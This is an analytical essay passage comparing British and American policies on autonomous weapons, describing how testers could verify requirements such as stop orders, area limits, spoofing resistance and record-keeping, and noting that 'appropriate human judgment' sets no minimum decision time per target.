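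Individual states can set their own rules without waiting for the talks in Geneva to produce an agreement. In its 2022 policy on military AI, Britain's defence ministry opposed weapons that would operate without meaningful human involvement appropriate to the context. The American directive does not state this objection, and allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews and comply with the law. The two policies may differ less in practice, because Britain did not require a person to approve each attack. A commander who sets a drone's target types, area and time limit before launch could count as appropriate involvement in some contexts.

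### Which duties a tester can check

Testers can check several of these duties directly. To see whether a weapon chooses new targets after losing contact, they can cut the link on a test range and put unapproved targets in front of it. They can also time how long the weapon takes to respond to a stop order and confirm that it ends its mission when its time limit expires. To test the limit on area, they also need to feed the weapon a false position, because a drone with perfect navigation will stay inside its boundary even if its designers made no allowance for error. To test the Senate draft's requirement for records, an inspector can pick an attack from an exercise and check whether the stored data show why the weapon chose that target.

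Other duties become testable only when someone adds a number. "Appropriate" anti-tamper measures could mean that a laboratory given a captured drone and 30 days fails to recover any key that works on another drone. Resistance to spoofing could mean passing a fixed set of recorded attacks, as Humphreys proposed for civilian receivers in 2012. Testing the requirement to face adaptive adversaries also takes a red team that can try new methods after each repair. The Pentagon has good reason to keep some of these figures secret, but it could publish the kind of test and whether the weapon passed.

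The central requirement in the American directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is the hardest to test, and the UN draft's "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is no more precise. Such phrases let governments with different views agree, and they give Congress or a court a standard to hold officials to after an attack goes wrong, but they do not specify what an engineer should build. One measurable part of human judgment is the time available for each decision. An operator who has to approve 40 targets an hour has 90 seconds for each, including the time to look at the picture and check for civilians. Neither the directive nor the UN draft sets a minimum time per target.
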